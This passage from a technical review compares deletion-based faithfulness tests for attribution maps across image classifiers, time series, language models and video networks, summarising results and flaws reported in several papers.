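| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | Integrated gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

Training an explanation method on a score doesn't guarantee that it will rank first. Ra-NEM was trained this way but came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because it predicts a map for each new image without testing the map on the classifier, so it sometimes marks the wrong area.

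Møller and colleagues reasonably argue that if the areas under these curves measure a desirable property, optimizing them is the principled way to obtain it. RISE and SEAMS already optimize something close to a preservation test. An engineer who wants to know which tenth of an image will preserve a classifier's answer when the rest is replaced with a given filling is better off searching for it directly.

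Møller and colleagues also prove that optimizing the area gives the best set of inputs of every size if these sets are nested, meaning that each best set contains all the smaller ones. Not every network satisfies this condition. In the earlier example, the network outputs the larger of 0.9·a·b and 0.8·c. The best single input is c but the best pair is a and b, so no single ranking gives the best set at both sizes. They accept that the condition is unrealistic for many networks, but point out that anyone who draws a single heat map makes the same assumption.

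The main worry is that the score stops being independent evidence when a method has been trained on the deletion test. A good score from a method that never used the test gives some reason to think the method found what the network relies on, but a method trained on the test may instead have learned to exploit its flaws. For example, scattered black pixels can lower a network's output whatever they cover, so an explainer trained with black pixels could learn to scatter its top choices. Both papers evaluated their explainers on photographs that weren't used for training, which guards against memorizing the photographs but not against exploiting flaws in the test, because the same flaws affect new photographs.

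The additional checks on Ra-NEM vary in strength. Møller and colleagues found that Ra-NEM's maps required deleting the smallest share of the image to change the prediction. On ResNet50 the share was 17%, against 24% for RISE, but this is another deletion test with zeros as the replacement. Ra-NEM's maps also changed almost completely when they randomized the classifier's weights. This was expected because the explainer takes its input from the classifier's internal layers, so randomizing them would change the map even if the original map were unfaithful. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE with all three replacements, but its lead was 0.199 with zeros and only 0.063 with blur.

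A planted shortcut is a more independent check because the target is known in advance and doesn't depend on a deletion score. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it recognized all the sunglasses images that contained the circle. They then applied an AHA explainer trained on the original classifier. At first, its maps highlighted ordinary features of the class and missed the shortcut. After up to five rounds of adjusting the explainer to the new classifier on the image being explained, the maps shifted towards the circle. The paper illustrates this with examples but doesn't give a success rate. The experiment also shows that, without such adjustment, a trained explainer's maps can describe the classifier it learned from instead of the one in use.

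## Time series, text and video

When inputs come in a fixed order, as in a sensor recording, a sentence or a film, a connected region is a stretch of neighbouring time points, words or frames. Such a stretch has only two ends, however long it is. If a tester deletes 100 of the 500 time points in a recording, deleting them as one window creates 2 borders between deleted and kept points. Deleting them at random creates about 160, or 80 times as many, which is roughly the same ratio as in the photograph with 9,000 deleted pixels.

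### Single time points and windows

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, compared two deletion tests for time series:

- **Temporal Importance** replaces the values that a map ranks highest, one after another, with the data's average value at that time. It stops after 20% of the input. The lower the average class probability along the way, the better the map.
- **Temporal Sequence** finds the single highest-ranked time point and replaces a whole window around it with average values. The score is the resulting drop in class probability.

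The window test uses only the location of the map's highest point, so two maps that share that point get the same score even if they disagree everywhere else. It also deletes only one window, so it favours maps whose peak falls in the middle of compact evidence. If a network relies on two separate spikes in a recording, the point test can delete both when the map marks them, but the window will usually cover only one.

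Löffler and colleagues ran nine explanation methods on two convolutional networks and six datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. The methods generally scored higher on single points than on windows. Löffler and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps highlight individual features but miss longer patterns. However, the two scores are hard to compare directly, because one averages the probability over many deletions and the other measures the drop after a single deletion. Comparing how each test ranks the methods is safer. Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM, a finer variant, did best on single points but comparatively badly on windows.

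On VGG-16, by contrast, Grad-CAM did worse on pixel deletion than maps with scattered pixels. The difference may come from the networks. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse on photographs, but one of the two time-series networks shortens a 500-point recording only to 486 points, so Grad-CAM has nearly one value per time point.

On two of the datasets, FordA and NATOPS, the window scores were low and varied little. Löffler and colleagues suspect that the evidence in these datasets isn't in one place, and they recommend the point test when in doubt. But on another dataset, FordB, a random map scored 0.57 on the point test, high enough for them to doubt the other maps' scores.

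How a network was trained also affected the two tests differently. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, should make it rely a little on each of many inputs. Penalties on large weights can make it rely on fewer. A small amount of dropout gave better point scores than the penalties did, while the penalties tended to improve the window scores. On FordA this happened even though the networks' accuracies were within 1% of each other. The results average only two training runs per setting, but they suggest that whether points or windows are the better unit depends on how many inputs a network relies on.

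### Scores that depend on the class

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tested 16 kinds of replacement, nine for single points and seven for windows a tenth of the series long. They replaced more and more of the top-ranked points until the network's prediction changed. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, point out that on most datasets, no more than 60% of the series ever changed class. They suspected that networks associate some replacement values with a particular class. If a network associates zeros with class A, replacing points with zeros won't move a series out of class A, however good the attribution map is.

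To check this, Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods on two networks and four UCR datasets, with 300 series per class. They replaced points in steps of 2%, up to half the series, in both removal orders. Their score D is the area between the two curves, so it works like the symmetric relevance gain. They then subtracted a penalty for differences between classes. For two classes with average scores D₀ and D₁, the adjusted score is:

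D_adj = D − ½ · |D₁ − D₀|

With the same number of series in each class, D is the average of D₀ and D₁, so the adjusted score is the lower of the two. The other class's score can then be calculated from D and the adjusted score. The table shows this calculation for occlusion maps of the InceptionTime network, with zeros as the replacement.

| Dataset | Average score | Adjusted score | Score of the better class |
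|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.54 |
| ElectricDevices (seven classes) | 0.269 | 0.162 | Can't be derived |

On FordA, the whole average comes from one class. For the other class, it made no difference whether the most or the least relevant points were perturbed first. The mix of classes can therefore decide the result. In Wafer, about 89% of the test series belong to one class. With that natural mix instead of equal numbers from each class, the average would be about 0.48 or 0.07, depending on which class is more common.

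Changing the replacement value didn't solve the problem on FordA and FordB. Baer and colleagues tried nine constants from −2 to 2, and none raised the adjusted score above 0.04 for any method or network. This fits the idea that replacement values carry a class meaning, as black squares did when they led a ResNet to predict "crossword puzzle". Another explanation is that, because FordA and FordB are anomaly-detection tasks, a network may detect signs of one class and predict the other when there are none. Deleting points from a series in that default class would then remove no evidence for the class, whatever the replacement value.

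### Checking against planted patterns

The follow-up *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial series so that the location of the distinguishing pattern is known. Each series has 150 points of random noise with a pattern (a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend) added at a random position. Class 1's pattern is twice as strong as class 0's in four datasets and twice as long, 60 points instead of 30, in the other four.

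They scored each map in two ways. One was the area between the deletion curves, replacing as many points as the pattern contains. The other measured how well the map's high scores matched the pattern's location. This second score uses the area A under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the top-ranked points lie inside the pattern and cover it. A random map gets an area of about p, the share of the series that the pattern occupies, so they rescaled it:

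A′ = (A − p) / (1 − p)

A random map therefore scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For a pattern of 60 points, p is 0.4, so an area of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

The location scores were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the deletion scores were better for class 0 in six of the eight. Within each class and dataset, the rank correlation between the two scores lay between −0.18 and 0.29. The following results are for sine waves of different strength, with zeros as the replacement:

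| Network | Map | Location, weak wave | Location, strong wave | Deletion, weak wave | Deletion, strong wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| ResNet | Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| InceptionTime | Occlusion | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |
| InceptionTime | Integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.645 | 0.537 | 0.415 |

The contradiction is much stronger for ResNet than for InceptionTime. Averaged over the three attribution methods, InceptionTime's deletion scores with zeros favoured class 1 in four of the eight datasets. The reversal therefore depends heavily on the network, which the overall count of six in eight does not show.

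When the deletion test disagrees with the known location of the pattern, the test isn't necessarily wrong, because the network may be using something other than the whole pattern. Baer and colleagues note that a network may recognize a raised level by its two edges alone, and a faithful map would then miss most of the pattern. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, a network can also tell a short wave from a long one by the plain noise where a long wave would have continued. That noise lies outside the marked pattern, so a faithful map of a short wave gets a lower score for highlighting it. Similarly, the blank left side of a handwritten 3 helps distinguish it from an 8, and flipping that area turned the 3 into an 8.

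The deletion test also isn't equally strict for both classes in those four datasets, because it replaces 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1. The datasets with different strengths don't have this flaw, because both classes have patterns of 60 points.

### Tokens and phrases

Most tests delete or keep individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes, although meaning often belongs to a phrase. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the example of a film review containing the words "very little positive". Deleting only "little" leaves "very positive", and the model's output may reverse because the deletion has created a new statement. Deleting the whole phrase removes the criticism without adding praise.

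Huang and Chan studied decoder-only models, which write one token at a time based on the text so far. They started from a test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, which is between 0 and 1, rather than removing the top tokens outright. It sets the internal representations of the tokens it doesn't keep to zero. The sufficiency score is 1 if the model's output matches its output on the full text, and 0 if it is no closer to that output than when all tokens are set to zero.

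The flaw is that maps with higher scores keep more text. These are results for the language model Llama on film reviews:

| Map | Words kept on average | Sufficiency score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

The random map beats all the established methods here simply because it keeps at least four times as many words. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, has the same advantage.

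Their remedy is to fix π, the expected share of tokens kept, by raising all of a map's scores to a power α chosen so that the average score equals π. For example, a map that gives four tokens the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 keeps 1.64 of them on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the map keeps 2.4 tokens on average, or 60%. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change. The tester repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

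With the amount fixed, every method beat the random map on average sufficiency, on both Llama and a second model, Mistral. The differences were less convincing in the corresponding deletion test. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on Llama, 0.919, against 0.779 for the random map, but three other methods did slightly worse than random. Grad-ELLM's lead also depends on one of the five datasets, BoolQ, where scores reached 2.4 because the scale has no upper limit. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57.

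The curves for a set of short film reviews show that most methods beat the random map on sufficiency only when the test kept at least half of the tokens. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the maps rank the wrong tokens highest.

Two inputs can also keep the same number of tokens but different amounts of information. Suppose a map gives each word of "very little positive" a score of 0.6. The test keeps or drops each word independently, so the full phrase remains in only 0.6³, or 22%, of the draws. In 24% of them, "positive" remains without "little", which turns criticism into praise. If the test kept the whole phrase with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise dropped it, it would still keep 1.8 words on average, but this reversal would never happen. A map that correctly marks phrases can therefore score worse than one that marks isolated words, even when both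 keep equally many tokens. Huang and Chan fix the number of tokens, which removes the largest unfairness, but they don't test phrases as units.

The deletion results also depended on whether the model recomputed its attention weights after the deletion, as it normally does. When Huang and Chan froze the weights at their values for the intact text, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine maps on Llama, though it stayed first on Mistral.

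### Frames, patches and space-time cells

Video has both kinds of region, stretches of time and areas of the picture. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, tested explanations of VideoMamba, a network that reads the patches of all the frames in sequence and carries a running summary that fades with each step. READ is their method for tracing that summary back to the patches. With 16 frames of 196 patches each, a clip has 3,136 space-time cells, and they ranked these at three levels:

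- **Frames:** rank whole frames, and delete or insert each one complete.
- **Patches:** rank the patches within each frame, and treat the same share of every frame.
- **Cells:** rank all the patches of all the frames together.

Deleting a sixteenth of the clip removes about 196 cells at every level. These cells make up one frame at the first level and about 12 patches in each frame at the second, and they can be anywhere in the clip at the third. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. The results are for the mid-sized network on Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, and COIN, a collection of instructional videos. MambaLRP is a version of LRP for this type of network.

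| Map | Frames, Something-Something | Frames, COIN | Patches, Something-Something | Patches, COIN | Cells, Something-Something | Cells, COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 0.154 | 0.298 | 0.364 | 0.467 | 0.390 | 0.547 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.253 | 0.451 | 0.564 | 0.474 | 0.610 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.250 | 0.217 | 0.265 |
| Centre | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
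| Random | −0.025 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.032 |

On COIN, READ is better at ranking frames, while MambaLRP is better at ranking patches and cells. All the attribution maps score much lower on frames than on patches, likely because neighboring frames show much of the same content. If the tester deletes one frame of someone opening a bottle, the bottle is still visible in the next, whereas deleting the highest-ranked patches of every frame can remove it from the whole clip.

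The random map scores slightly below zero because the network receives less of the clip during insertion (47% on average) than during deletion (53%). This is because the test inserts between 1/16 and 14/16 of the clip and deletes the same shares. A map that scores exactly zero is therefore a little better than chance.

Trędowicz and colleagues removed cells in two ways. Masking fills them with an average colour and keeps the length of the sequence. Pruning leaves them out, which shortens the sequence. Pruning avoids having to choose a colour, much as attention masking does in a transformer. But VideoMamba's summary fades with every step, so pruning also changes how much the summary retains of the remaining cells.

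The choice between masking and pruning can reverse a result. READ has a setting that controls how strongly it suppresses cells on which the network's layers disagree. On Something-Something, weaker suppression improved the patch and cell scores with masking but worsened them with pruning. The frame scores improved with both.

Order in time also creates a bias with no close counterpart in photographs. VideoMamba's backward pass reads the first frame last, just before the classifier uses the summary, so that frame has faded least. On Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67% of clips and READ in 28%, compared with 6% expected by chance. The maps may still be faithful, since the network may rely more on the first frame. On Something-Something, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 36% of clips and READ in 7%, yet MambaLRP scored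 better on the frame test. A control map that always ranks the first frame highest would show how much of a method's score comes from this preference, which the centre map in the table can't show.

In a further preservation test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top-ranked frames, masked the others and measured the network's accuracy. Frames chosen by the maps gave higher accuracy than evenly spaced frames, which are a stricter control than random ones because they cover the whole action. On COIN, keeping a moderate number of frames chosen by READ or MambaLRP could give higher accuracy than the full clip. The masked frames had presumably supported other answers, as in the photograph of a porcupine that scored higher with most of it blurred.

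### What carries over from images

Redundant evidence, the side effects of replacement values and the random control clearly matter in ordered data too. The isolation effect is less certain. The count of borders predicts it for time series, but none of these studies deleted the same number of points individually and in windows while holding everything else fixed. The two tests of Löffler and colleagues can't confirm it, because they also differ in how they use the map and compute the score. Recordings would suit such an experiment, since a tester can slide a window along the series to get a control of exactly the same length.

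Filling gaps from neighbouring values works only partly for time series, text and video. Interpolation can fill a few missing points in a smooth temperature record, but it can't recover a missing word by averaging the words on either side. In video, neighbouring frames are often so similar that copying one into the gap would restore the deleted evidence.

No equivalent of superpixels suits every kind of sequence. A tester can divide text into phrases and video into shots, but these units vary greatly in length. Testers usually divide a time series into windows of fixed length, such as the tenth of a series that Schlegel and Keim used, but a window boundary can split a pattern in two.
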